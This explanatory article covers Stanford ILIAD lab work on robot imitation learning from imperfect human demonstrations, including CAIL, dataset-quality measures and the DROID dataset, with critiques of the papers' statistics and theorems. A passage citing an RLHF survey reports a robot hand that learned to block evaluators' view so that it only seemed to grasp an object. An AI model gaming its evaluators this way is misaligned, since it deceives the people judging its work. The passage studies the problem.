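# Learning from Imperfect Human Demonstrations: The Work of Stanford's ILIAD Lab

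## Imitation learning and the ways demonstrations go wrong

Imitation learning trains a robot from recordings of someone doing the task, usually a person steering the robot by remote control. Engineers don't have to specify in numbers what a good performance is. But the robot learns from whatever the person did, and people steering robot arms are often slow or inconsistent. Dorsa Sadigh's research group at Stanford, the Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (ILIAD), has published several papers on learning from such people. The papers are part of the group's wider stated mission of developing "theoretical foundations for human-robot and human-AI interaction".

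### States, actions and returns

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) used eight test tasks. In one, a simulated robot arm has to pick up a square nut and fit it over a peg. Their datasets are now called robomimic.

The *state* is the situation at one instant, here the nut's position and orientation, the gripper's position relative to the nut, and how far the fingers are open. An *action* is the next command to the arm. Here each command is a list of seven numbers (three for moving the hand, three for rotating it, and one for the fingers), and the arm receives twenty commands a second. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A *demonstration*, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and the actions taken in them.

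The *reward* is a number attached to each step. In the nut task it is 1 when the nut is on the peg and 0 before that. The *return* is the total reward along a trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that a reward t steps in is multiplied by γ^t. An experienced operator needed 151 steps on average, about seven and a half seconds, while the least experienced operators in the same study needed 357. With γ = 0.999, and counting only the moment of success, a 151-step demonstration has a return of about 0.86 and a 357-step one about 0.70. Without discounting, both would have a return of 1, since both put the nut on the peg.

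### Behavioural cloning and distribution shift

The simplest way to learn from such recordings is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. Each recorded state s is an input, the operator's action a is the correct output, and training adjusts the policy π until the average of ‖π(s) − a‖² over the recorded pairs is small. This requires no reward function and no practice on the robot.

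A robot's action determines the state it has to deal with next, whereas in most supervised learning a wrong prediction has no effect on the next input. Suppose the gripper closes a few millimetres off and the nut tilts. If the operators never tilted a nut, the training data contain no examples of how to handle a tilted nut, and the robot's next action will probably be worse. The gap between the states a learned policy visits and the states in its training demonstrations is called *distribution shift*.

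Even small error rates add up over a long task. If the policy has a 1% chance of an error at each step, the chance of getting through 150 steps without one is 0.99^150, or about 22%. Over the slower operators' 357 steps, it is under 3%. To get through 150 steps without an error nine times out of ten, the policy would need an error rate of about 0.07% per step. These figures are only illustrative because they treat errors as independent, whereas distribution shift makes a second error more likely than the first. However, many small errors do no harm, and a policy can recover from some of the others if the demonstrations include recoveries.

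Most of the later work on data quality uses two quantities from information theory to state the problem more exactly. *Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If operators always grasp the nut from the left, the entropy of that choice is 0; if they grasp it from each side half the time, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. The *KL divergence* from distribution p to distribution q, the sum of p·log(p/q) over all outcomes, measures how poorly q approximates p. It is zero when the two match, and swapping p and q generally changes its value.

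In *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), including Sadigh, write the aim of imitation as minimising the divergence from the states the policy visits to those the expert visits. Behavioural cloning instead minimises a divergence in the opposite order, from the expert's actions to the policy's, averaged over states that the expert visited. In the earlier example, where operators split evenly between left and right, a policy that always goes left may do the task perfectly well. The divergence from policy to operators is only 1 bit, but the divergence from operators to policy, which behavioural cloning uses, is infinite because the policy gives zero probability to going right. Cloning therefore pushes a policy to cover everything in the data, including the mistakes.

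### Inferring the goal instead of copying the motion

*Inverse reinforcement learning* instead looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour scores well, then trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much of that reward as possible. The advantage is that a goal still applies in unfamiliar states. A tilted nut, for example, still belongs on the peg. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and the trial and error usually requires a simulator.

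The adversarial form trains two networks against each other. The current policy runs and produces state-action pairs, and a *discriminator*, a classifier, learns to distinguish them from the demonstrated pairs. The policy then trains on a reward that is high for pairs the discriminator classifies as demonstrated, and the cycle repeats. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known version, the reward is the log-odds that a pair came from a demonstration, which is about 1.4 when the discriminator puts the probability at 80%, zero at 50%, and about −1.4 at 20%. If the policy imitates the demonstrations perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than 50% on any pair.

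The adversarial methods drift less than behavioural cloning because the policy trains on states it actually reaches, but both approaches treat the demonstrations as the standard. A policy that perfectly imitates a clumsy operator will therefore be clumsy too. Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning (CAIL), the lab's 2021 method, changes the standard by giving some state-action pairs more weight than others.

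### Kinds of flaw

In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, a doctoral thesis that Sadigh supervised, Cao (2022) sorts imperfect demonstrations into three categories: suboptimal, cross-domain and infeasible.

*Suboptimal* demonstrations come from the robot that will learn from them, but the behaviour is not the best possible. They range from random motion to near-optimal behaviour, so it helps to divide them further.

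- Random noise, such as a trembling hand, does relatively little damage to behavioural cloning if the errors point in all directions, because with enough data they average out.
- Inefficient but successful behaviour is worse in this respect. If an operator always swings wide before approaching the nut, averaging preserves the detour and the policy learns it.
- Failure is the obvious case, yet a demonstration that ends with a dropped nut may contain a perfectly good approach and grasp.

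The last point is one reason to score individual state-action pairs as well as whole demonstrations. Cao wants to use demonstrations that succeed at parts of the task while filtering out the harmful ones.

Return can be a misleading measure of a demonstration's quality, as Cao shows with a simple case. A car that starts one step from its goal collects a higher return than a car that starts far away and drives flawlessly. Ranking by return would discard the second car's demonstration, which is the only one that shows the long route. One method in the thesis therefore compares each demonstration's return with the best recorded return from a similar starting point. This method requires the return of every demonstration.

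*Cross-domain* demonstrations come from a different body, or from a world with different physics, but still correspond to something the learner can do. The demonstrator may have made no mistakes. Cao's example is a pair of simulated walking robots, one with four legs and one with five. It is hard to say how their joint angles correspond, but a person can easily tell whether the two robots are in the same place. The method uses such judgements to help learn a translation between the bodies.

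*Infeasible* demonstrations come from a body unlike the learner's and show motions the learner cannot reproduce. For example, when an arm with seven joints puts a book on a shelf, some demonstrations may carry it over the books already there and others around them. An arm with three joints that moves only in one plane can copy the first kind but not the second, and if it follows the second as closely as it can, it may hit the books.

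Cao's first remedy is to train a model on random motions of the learner's body to estimate which action leads from one state to the next. Replaying a demonstration through this model shows how far the learner would stray from it, and the further it strays, the less weight the demonstration gets. The second remedy uses reinforcement learning to find out how closely the learner can follow the demonstration. In a test on a simulated swimming robot, a standard adversarial learner reached an average return of about 31, the first remedy 49 and the second 75, with wide spreads around all three. The demonstrations averaged 106, and each was optimal for the body that produced it, so a dataset can do harm even when every demonstration in it is good.

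This scheme has no category for good strategies that conflict. If half the operators bring the nut round the left side of an obstacle and half round the right, the action that minimises squared error is the average of the two, which is straight ahead into the obstacle. A policy that outputs several weighted options can keep both routes, and Mandlekar and colleagues gave most of their cloning policies for human data five such options, but the policy still has more to learn than it would from one consistent operator. Grading demonstrations one at a time does not help, because each deserves a high grade and the problem arises only when they are combined.

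A single operator can also produce this kind of conflict. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people do not act on the current state alone; what they did a moment ago or the device in their hand may also affect their actions. Hejna and colleagues add a case where the operator can see an object hidden from the robot's camera. In both cases, the recording shows different actions in what looks like the same state, and the learner cannot detect that there was a reason for the difference.

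### Human demonstrations at three skill levels

Much of the early evidence on flawed demonstrations came from artificially generated ones. One of Cao's tests, on a simulated two-joint arm, used 94 trajectories from a random policy, 5 from a half-trained one and 1 from an optimal one. People probably make different mistakes, because an inexperienced person usually knows what the task is but does it badly, while an untrained policy moves at random.

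The robomimic data are useful because real people produced them. The operators controlled simulated arms with smartphones and watched the result on video in a web browser, some from thousands of miles away. For most tasks, the *proficient-human* set holds 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator. Two operators worked together on Transport, a task that needs two arms. The *multi-human* set holds 300 demonstrations by six operators, 50 each. Two were experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse").

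The average length of a demonstration, in steps, gives a rough picture of the differences. The figure after the ± is the standard deviation.

| Operators | Lift a cube | Move a can | Nut on peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient (one person) | 48 ± 6 | 116 ± 14 | 151 ± 20 |
| Better (two people) | 72 ± 24 | 143 ± 29 | 185 ± 46 |
| Okay (two people) | 94 ± 30 | 181 ± 47 | 265 ± 78 |
| Worse (two people) | 145 ± 40 | 304 ± 148 | 357 ± 150 |

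Mandlekar and colleagues treat length as a proxy for quality, which seems reasonable here, but the lengths vary widely. With a standard deviation of 150 steps, some of the "worse" pair's nut demonstrations must have been about as quick as a typical one from the "better" pair. Because the labels rate people rather than individual demonstrations, a method that relies on them will misjudge some demonstrations. Six people are also too few to show many of the ways humans can demonstrate a task badly.

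The same study includes a cleaner test of how methods handle failed demonstrations. From each of 100 starting positions, one experienced operator recorded two demonstrations, placing a can in the correct bin in one and tossing it out of the robot's workspace in the other. The two recordings are much alike up to the grasp, so a method that can tell good behaviour from bad ought to find the difference, but most of the methods in the study struggled even on this test.

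### Does quality matter at scale?

A few hundred demonstrations can be checked by hand, but this is harder for DROID, a dataset that Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) collected over twelve months at 13 institutions. It contains 76,000 successful demonstrations, or 350 hours, by 50 collectors in 564 scenes. The collectors marked each attempt as a success or not, and the release includes about 16,000 unsuccessful attempts in addition to the 76,000. To make the data varied, the collection software picked tasks at random from the collector's list and occasionally prompted the collector to move a camera or change the lighting.

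DROID has since become a common example of a large dataset with low-quality data. Hejna and colleagues write that the OpenVLA team significantly down-weighted it because it "was found to hurt performance rather than help". OpenVLA is a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) give a milder account in *OpenVLA*. They cautiously limited DROID to 10% of the training mixture. The model represents each action as a string of tokens, with 256 possible values per dimension, and its accuracy in predicting these tokens stayed low on DROID throughout training. The team removed the dataset for the final third of training to avoid the risk of harming the finished model.

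That was a precaution, and the paper reports no comparison showing that DROID made the robot worse. It suggests that fitting so much variety might require a larger model or a larger share of DROID in the mixture. Inconsistent operators would explain the low accuracy just as well. The later paper puts the point more strongly than the earlier evidence allows, though this is hardly a dispute between rival groups, since Sadigh is an author of all three papers.

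Other results also count against calling DROID harmful. Khazatsky and colleagues found that training with it improved performance by 20% on average over approaches using earlier large datasets, across six tasks and four locations. *FAST* (2025) describes a policy trained on the full dataset and then tested in new surroundings without further training. *Green-VLA* (2026) gives DROID the highest weight of any single-arm dataset in its mixture, citing DROID's size, variety and smoother trajectories.

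Researchers clean DROID before training on it. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2*, report that a substantial fraction of the episodes contain idle stretches, failed attempts or repetitive instructions, and they train on a filtered subset. *Cloak* (2026) drops every episode with a failure label, about 22% of 95,000, and then a further 1.7% of the remainder for suspect camera positions. *From Pixels to Actions* (November 2026) still includes DROID in its training data, after checks for faults such as impossible joint readings and corrupt episodes. The checks listed in the last two papers catch faults that are obvious in the recorded data, but they would miss a demonstration that reaches the goal by a clumsy detour, or two operators who do the same task in incompatible ways.

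## Weighting demonstrations by learned confidence

*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) presents CAIL, which learns a weight, called the *confidence*, for each state-action pair in every demonstration instead of dropping whole episodes. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Cao and Sadigh worked on it at Stanford, and the other two authors at Tsinghua University. CAIL also needs a few of the demonstrations to be ranked from best to worst.

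### What earlier methods had to be told

The methods that CAIL competes with differ mainly in what someone has to tell them about quality.

In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) present *2IWIL* (two-step importance weighting imitation learning), which requires confidence scores for part of the data. Each score is the probability that a state-action pair came from an optimal policy. A classifier learns from these scores to estimate the missing ones, and an adversarial learner then imitates the reweighted data. In their tests, a pre-trained classifier replaced the human scorer and scored 20% of the data.

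*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, which needs only a ranking of the demonstrations. T-REX trains a network to give higher-ranked trajectories a higher total reward, then trains a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning. Because the policy is optimized for whatever made one trajectory better than another, it can outperform all of them. With 12 ranked trajectories per game, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games.

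*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) describes *D-REX*, a method that generates its own ranking. It clones the demonstrations, adds increasing random noise to the cloned policy, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. That assumption is reasonable if the cloned policy is much better than random, which it may not be if many of the demonstrations are failures. Noise can even improve a policy that reliably steers into an obstacle.

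A learner could also try to find the weights without outside information, but *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) warns that learned confidence is likely to drift towards the poor demonstrations when they dominate the data. CAIL relies on its ranking to prevent this.

### The learning loop

Let p_d(s, a) be the distribution of state-action pairs in the demonstrations. CAIL multiplies it by the confidence β:

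p_new(s, a) = β(s, a) · p_d(s, a)

The weights average 1. A pair with a weight of 2 counts double, and one with a weight of 0 has no influence. Zhang and colleagues define the best weights as those that give the policy matching p_new the highest expected return. Reweighting cannot add an action that nobody demonstrated, so the data must contain some useful behavior.

The learner does not know the true return, so CAIL uses two losses in its place. The *inner loss* is the loss from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), with each demonstrated pair weighted in proportion to its confidence when the discriminator trains. The *outer loss* compares AIRL's learned reward with the ranking. For every two ranked trajectories, CAIL adds up the learned rewards along each. The loss is zero if the totals are in the right order, and otherwise it is the difference between them.

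Each round of training has three steps, where θ stands for the parameters of the imitation model and μ and α are step sizes:

1. A trial update of the model with the current weights: θ′ = θ − μ∇L_in(θ, β).
2. An update of the weights, using the outer loss of the trial model: β_new = β − α∇L_out(θ′), with the gradient taken with respect to β.
3. The real update, which starts again from the old θ but uses the new weights: θ_new = θ − μ∇L_in(θ, β_new).

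The trial update is necessary because the weights do not appear in the outer loss and affect it only by changing what the model learns. By the chain rule, a pair's confidence rises if training on it would reduce the ranking loss and falls if training on it would increase that loss.

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a bottle past an obstacle, and each step is either direct or a detour. Trajectory A has ten direct steps, trajectory B has ten detour steps, and A is ranked higher. Most of the other demonstrations take the detour, so the learned reward is currently 0.3 for a direct step and 0.5 for a detour step. The totals are 3 for A and 5 for B, which reverses the ranking and gives a ranking loss of 2.

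To simplify the arithmetic, this example uses one pair of each kind, both with a weight of 1, and omits the policy's own samples and the rescaling of the weights. The discriminator's probability is 1/(1 + e^−r) for a reward r. With μ = 0.1, the trial update raises both rewards, since both steps appear in the demonstrations, and the totals become 3.43 and 5.38. Raising the reward for direct steps reduces the ranking loss, while raising it for detours increases the loss, so with α = 0.5 the confidence of the direct step rises to 1.21 and that of the detour falls to 0.81. CAIL then discards the trial update, returns to rewards of 0.3 and 0.5, and trains with the new weights. The totals become 3.52 and 5.31, giving a loss of 1.79, compared with 1.95 under equal weights.

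The order is still wrong, so further rounds would keep shifting weight from detours to direct steps until A's total passes B's. The ranking loss and its gradient are then zero, and the weights stop changing. A neural network also tends to give similar rewards to similar steps, so direct steps in unranked demonstrations gain confidence as well. A few ranked trajectories can therefore influence the weights of all the others.

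### Results on machine-made mistakes

Zhang and colleagues tested CAIL in four environments: Reacher, a simulated two-link arm that has to touch a target; Ant, a simulated four-legged walker; and the bottle task on a simulated arm and on a real one. Each had 200 demonstrations, of which 5% were ranked, giving ten ranked trajectories, or 45 comparisons.

For Reacher and Ant, the demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning agent saved at five points in its training, the last after it had converged. For the two arms, the researchers hand-crafted trajectories ranging from nearly optimal to colliding with the obstacle. The rankings followed the true returns. The experiments therefore did not test demonstrations by people struggling with the controls or the mistakes people make when they rank.

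The table gives the average return and its standard deviation across runs.

| Environment | CAIL | 2IWIL | AIRL | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −7.8 ± 1.5 | −23.1 ± 3.8 | −25.9 ± 2.3 | −4.3 |
| Ant | 3,826 ± 940 | 3,474 ± 272 | 3,016 ± 1,029 | 4,787 |
| Simulated arm | −62.9 ± 50.6 | −120.6 ± 122.8 | −237.0 ± 230.5 | −35.4 |
| Real arm | −34.3 ± 1.2 | −52.4 ± 7.2 | −597.8 ± 752.1 | −31.1 |

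CAIL has the best average in every case. The very low returns on the arms come largely from a penalty of 2,000 for dropping the bottle or moving the obstacle. CAIL succeeded in all 100 trials on each arm. 2IWIL also had a high success rate but took longer detours.

The statistical evidence for CAIL is weaker than the averages suggest. Its advantage over 2IWIL is not significant at the usual 5% level on Ant (p = 0.14) or the simulated arm (p = 0.097). In the other two environments, the paper tests CAIL against a baseline it wrongly identifies as the closest. In Reacher that baseline is T-REX, whose return in the appendix is −66.4, far behind 2IWIL's. On the real arm it is AIRL, although 2IWIL again came much closer.

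This mix-up is harmless. A t-test that allows for unequal variances reproduces all four published p-values from the appendix's averages and standard deviations, with ten runs per method. The same test gives p-values below 0.0001 against 2IWIL for both Reacher and the real arm.

The comparison with 2IWIL somewhat favours CAIL, however, because CAIL was built to use rankings, the only information Zhang and colleagues had. 2IWIL needs scores, so they converted the rankings into evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that these scores are probably inaccurate, since demonstrations next to each other in a ranking can be nearly equal in quality or far apart.

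In the first of two further experiments, the researchers removed all the optimal demonstrations from the Ant data. CAIL still performed best, this time with a clear advantage over 2IWIL (p = 0.0067). AIRL improved at first and then got worse, settling at about the average quality of the demonstrations.

In the second, they varied the number of ranked trajectories in Reacher. CAIL reached −8.0 with two ranked trajectories (one comparison) and −7.8 with all 200 (19,900 comparisons). T-REX improved from −83.7 to −27.2 over the same range.

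Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that CAIL uses rankings efficiently, but it is odd that 19,899 extra comparisons made no visible difference. It is also odd that performance on Ant was stable for any confidence step size α between 0.001 and 100, since α scales every change to the weights. The weights were not meaningless, because the average confidence rose with the quality of the policy that produced the demonstrations, but it is less clear how much of the gain came from the ranking. The paper does not report a run with a shuffled or reversed ranking, which would have helped to answer that.

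### What the theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues also offer two theorems on convergence. The first is that the ranking loss never increases from one round to the next. It assumes that the gradients of the two losses point in sufficiently similar directions at every step, so that whatever improves the imitation also improves the ranking. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. In the proof, the algorithm skips the update when the condition fails, but the three-step loop contains no such check.

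The second theorem concerns the speed of convergence. If training runs for T steps with μ = C₂/T and α = C₁/√T, for some constants C₁ and C₂, the smallest squared gradient of the outer loss with respect to the weights shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. The paper concludes that the weights approach the ones that minimise the ranking loss, provided this loss is convex in the weights.

A gradient near zero usually means that small changes would no longer help. Here it has a simpler cause. The weights affect the outer loss only through the trial update, and the size of that update is proportional to μ. The appendix's own proof accordingly bounds the gradient by μσσ₁, where σ and σ₁ are fixed limits on the gradients involved. Substituting μ = C₂/T gives:

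‖∇L_out‖ ≤ C₂σσ₁/T

This holds for any weights. If all the constants are 1 and T is 10,000, the theorem bounds the squared gradient at roughly 0.01, but the inequality already bounds it at 0.00000001, even if the weights have not improved at all.

The same substitution limits how far the weights can move. Each step changes them by at most α times the gradient, so all T steps together change them by at most C₁C₂σσ₁/√T. In the numerical example, this limit is 0.01, while the weights average 1. Under the theorem's settings, longer training therefore keeps the weights closer to their starting values, and the proof gives no reason to think that CAIL finds good weights. This argument does not cover the experiments, where Zhang and colleagues tuned the step sizes.

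A low ranking loss also does not guarantee a good policy. A learned reward that gave all ten ranked trajectories the same total would have a ranking loss of only about 0.0001 over the 45 comparisons, yet it would provide no information about how to do the task. T-REX uses a different loss, which would be about 0.69 per comparison for such a reward.

### Wrong and biased rankings

Outside a simulator, a person has to supply the ranking. Zhang and colleagues prefer rankings to scores partly because scores can be biased. For example, a cautious person may give the same demonstration a lower score than an optimistic person would. If one person ranks all the demonstrations, this difference disappears because only the order counts, but that person can still get the order wrong.

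The form of the ranking loss suggests what those mistakes would do. In the bottle example, a reversed ranking would match the learned reward's wrong order, so the loss would be zero and the weights would stay equal. The arm would then learn the detour, as it would under plain AIRL.

Ranking mistakes could do more damage when the learned reward is right. All the correct comparisons then have zero loss, so only the wrong ones change the weights, and the correct ones don't counteract them until the learned reward violates one of them. The loss also grows with the difference between the two trajectories' total rewards, so swapping two nearly equal trajectories should matter little, but ranking a collision above a clean run could matter a great deal. If the ranking consists of a single comparison, one mistake makes the whole ranking wrong.

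The most relevant measurements come from T-REX. Brown and colleagues randomly swapped neighbours in a ranking of demonstrations by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. T-REX performed fairly well until about 15% of the comparisons were wrong, but swapping neighbours mostly produces the milder kind of error.

They also asked online workers to compare videos of Atari games, collected six judgements for each pair and used the most common answer. Accuracy ranged from 59% to 88% depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. Accuracy does not fully explain where it succeeded. In Beam Rider, 63% of the comparisons were right and T-REX scored 3,457, slightly above the 3,336 it scored with a perfect ranking. In Enduro, 59% were right and its score fell from 587 to 0.03. These figures may not carry over to CAIL, which uses its ranking differently, but they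 suggest that people's rankings can be far from the true order.

Wu and colleagues similarly tested 2IWIL by adding random noise to its scores on Ant, and found it quite robust. The noise was as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so errors could cancel out. Errors that are all in one direction are harder to handle, and later comparisons do not necessarily test for them either. For example, *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) gave 2IWIL scores computed from the demonstrators' rewards.

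In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that Sadigh co-authored, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write that people do often err in the same direction. The survey mostly concerns language models, which learn from people's comparisons of their answers. In the studies it cites, annotators agreed with each other or with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time.

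In one of its examples, people judged flat images of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead, and from that angle nobody could tell the difference. Asking more people to judge the same images would not have helped, since they would all have made the same mistake. A ranking of bottle trajectories could go wrong in the same way if the camera hid the gap between the arm and the obstacle.

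Casper and colleagues recommend techniques that distinguish between people by expertise or confidence, and cite CAIL as one that handles confidence. That reading is generous, because CAIL assigns confidence to demonstrated actions rather than to people, and it treats the ranking as correct no matter who made it.

Several methods since CAIL have tried to use fewer labels, and each makes some other assumption instead. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, object to labels of any kind because watching and grading demonstrations is slow and subjective. They assume that all the demonstrations are attempts to convey one consistent policy, and let the learner adjust the recorded actions slightly to find it. Bu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning*, derive confidence scores from the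 recorded transitions, without true rewards or active human supervision. They report that this raised their baseline's success rate by 40.3% on average, and that penalising bad data matched human intent better than filtering it out.

In the Stanford lab's follow-up, *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022) trained a confidence predictor on labelled demonstrations from a related environment, such as a four-legged walker, and applied it to unlabelled demonstrations from a five-legged walker. They also carried labels over from a simulated arm to a real one that places a cube on a shelf. The labels in the first environment must still be correct, and the two environments must correspond closely enough for the labels to transfer.

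*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the demonstrators' identities, as the earlier method ILEED does. Its method learns to separate optimal from suboptimal state-action pairs without labels, but it cannot tell which group is which, so an expert has to answer at least one question. CAIL's success in Reacher with a single comparison may have a similar explanation. If good and bad behaviour already look very different in the data, one correct answer may be enough to show which is which, though a single wrong answer could reverse them.

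## Measuring the quality of a demonstration dataset

CAIL needs someone to rank at least a few of the demonstrations. In *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) asked more basic questions about what makes a dataset good for imitation and whether this can be measured before training a policy. All three were at Stanford, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS.

### Quality as faithful reproduction

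Suppose a demonstrator with policy π_E records a dataset D_N of N demonstrations, and a learning algorithm A turns it into a policy π_A. Let ρ_π be the distribution of states that a policy π visits, averaged over the steps of the task. Belkhale and colleagues define the quality of the dataset as

Q(D_N; π_E, A) = −D_f(ρ_πA, ρ_πE)

where D_f is any of a family of measures of mismatch that includes the KL divergence. Quality is therefore the negative of distribution shift. The best possible score is 0, which means that the learned policy visits each state exactly as often as the demonstrator did.

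Under this definition, a dataset's quality also depends on the algorithm trained on it. In the robomimic study, for example, Mandlekar and colleagues trained two cloning policies on Square, the task of fitting a nut over a peg. One used only the current state, while the other, a recurrent network, also used earlier states. With 100 demonstrations from the "better" operators, the memoryless policy succeeded 58.7% of the time and the recurrent one 66.0%. Adding 100 demonstrations from the "worse" operators lowered the memoryless policy's success rate to 46.7% but raised the recurrent one's to 73.3%.

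The definition also contains no reward, so it measures how well a learner can reproduce the demonstrator, not how good the demonstrator is. If an operator always tosses the can out of the workspace, a policy that copies this perfectly gets the top score without ever completing the task. Belkhale and colleagues avoid this extreme case by assuming that every demonstration is successful, so someone still has to separate successes from failures. Even then, an operator who reaches the goal by the same long detour every time could score very well.

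Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested both sides of this difference in a simple simulated pick-and-place task, with defects in 40% of the demonstrations. One dataset had small disturbances such as shaky actions, and policies trained on it succeeded 55.3% of the time, compared with 72.0% for clean data. In the other, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object on the way to the goal. Policies trained on that dataset succeeded 36.0% of the time, compared with 62.7% for clean data. Bedi attributes the difference to averaging, which removes most of the shakiness but preserves the early release.

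A smoothness score computed from the actions rated a demonstration with an early release above a clean one about three times out of four. Bedi deliberately chose a defect that would be hard to see in the actions, and each success rate comes from only three training runs. But the example shows that a smooth, repeatable demonstration can still be bad.

### What the bound on distribution shift implies

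Nobody can compute Q without first training the policy and running it. Belkhale and colleagues therefore look for properties of the data that affect it, beginning with *action divergence*, the difference between the learned policy's actions and the demonstrator's in the same state. Their Theorem 4.1 relates the two. For a task of H steps,

D_KL(ρ_πA, ρ_πE) ≤ (1/H) · Σ (H − t) · E[D_KL(π_A(·|s), π_E(·|s))]

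The sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1, and the expectation E is over the states that the learned policy visits at step t.

The bound includes the factor H − t because a wrong action affects the states at every later step. In a task of 100 steps, the weight on a divergence falls from 1 at the first step to 0.01 at the last. If the action divergence is 0.01 at every step, the bound is 0.505 over 100 steps and 1.005 over 200. Quick demonstrations should therefore be easier to imitate, provided hurrying does not make the operator less consistent.

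This is only an upper limit, and a policy can differ from the demonstrator in ways that hardly change where the robot goes. The theorem can also fail to limit distribution shift, because the policies in the paper's main experiments output a single exact action. If the demonstrator's actions have any continuous spread, the KL divergence from such a policy to the demonstrator is infinite.

Belkhale and colleagues then recommend *action consistency*, which means that demonstrators should act as similarly as possible in similar states and so minimise the entropy of π_E. This advice is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorem, as a simple case shows.

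Suppose that an operator's action in some state is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ. A learner knows σ and estimates m by averaging n recorded actions. If its estimate is â, the KL divergence between the two policies is (â − m)²/(2σ²). The average value of (â − m)² is σ²/n, so the expected divergence is

(σ²/n) / (2σ²) = 1/(2n)

With ten recorded actions, this is 0.05 whether the operator's hand varies by 1 mm or 10 mm. A shakier operator makes the mean harder to estimate, but an error of a given size is also smaller relative to the operator's own variation, and the two effects cancel exactly.

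The squared error in the action, σ²/n, does depend on the noise. With ten samples it is 0.1 mm² for the steadier operator and 10 mm² for the shakier one. This error moves the arm off course, which is a good reason to prefer consistent actions, but the argument depends on measuring error in millimetres rather than in KL divergence.

Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, make the argument in that form. (Cui is also an author of the 2023 paper.) They show that the expected squared error of a cloned policy splits into two parts:

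E‖π(s) − a‖² = E‖π(s) − μ(s)‖² + average variance of a given s

Here μ(s) is the demonstrator's mean action in state s. Training can reduce the gap between the policy and this mean, but no policy can remove the variance, which Kulkarni and colleagues call the noise floor. They argue that a high floor can worsen performance because errors compound over a long task.

However, a high floor on the training loss does not mean that the robot makes large errors. A policy that outputs the exact mean action has the same floor, yet the robot does not shake when running it. Variance is harmful when there are too few samples to estimate the mean, or when the mean is a bad action, such as when half the operators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. Kulkarni and colleagues present the compounding argument as motivation and do not claim that it proves their experimental gains.

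### Noise in the system and thin coverage

The other property is *transition diversity*, which is how much the next state varies, due to noise in the system, for a given state and action. If a gripper slips or an arm overshoots, the demonstrator has to recover, and the recording shows the learner how. But noise also spreads a fixed number of demonstrations over more states, so each region gets fewer examples.

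Theorem 4.3 concerns this second effect. It assumes that the learned policy is perfect in every demonstrated state and that the next state is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each dimension. *Coverage* is the probability that the next state at test time falls within ε of at least one of N demonstrated next states.

The June 2023 preprint of *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* gave an exact formula for coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single demonstrated state is close enough to the test state. The formula treats the N comparisons as independent, but they all involve the same test state. If that state is unusual, all the demonstrated states are likely to be too far from it.

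The formula therefore overstates coverage. For a one-dimensional state with ε = σ/10 and N = 100, it gives 99.7%. Averaging correctly over the possible test states gives 95.3%, so misses are about fifteen times as common as the formula implies.

The published version replaces the formula with a lower bound:

coverage ≥ 1 − [1 − (cε/σ)^d · exp(−α²d)]^N − exp(−(α − 1)²d)

Here d is the number of dimensions of the state, c is 1/√(2π), and α can be any number from 1 upwards, chosen to make the bound as high as possible. The new proof avoids the earlier mistake by dividing the space into small bins and considering which bin the test state falls into, but the resulting bound is very loose. In the same example, it is below zero for every allowed α, and guaranteeing coverage of even 50% would take more than 2,600 samples.

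The general conclusion holds, since more noise does reduce coverage when N and ε stay the same. The further claim, that increasing N affects the bound much more than reducing σ, is harder to accept. The chance of a close match depends on σ through (ε/σ)^d. When that chance is small and the state has ten dimensions, halving the noise improves the bound about as much as collecting 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many demonstrations.

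An appendix theorem supports the opposite effect, that noise in the data can make up for errors in the learned policy. It has a similar weakness, because it pairs N next states from the policy with N demonstrated ones and counts a success if any policy state is closer to the mean than its partner. With a perfect policy and N = 10, the probability of success is 99.9%. But a robot gets only one next state, and the probability that this state is closer to the mean than the farthest of the ten demonstrated states is 10/11, or about 91%.

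### Experiments with added noise

Belkhale and colleagues then tested the two properties on scripted controllers, which solve the task by hand-written rules, in two environments called Square and PMObstacle. In PMObstacle, a point moves in two dimensions towards a target, and demonstrations pass an obstacle on either side.

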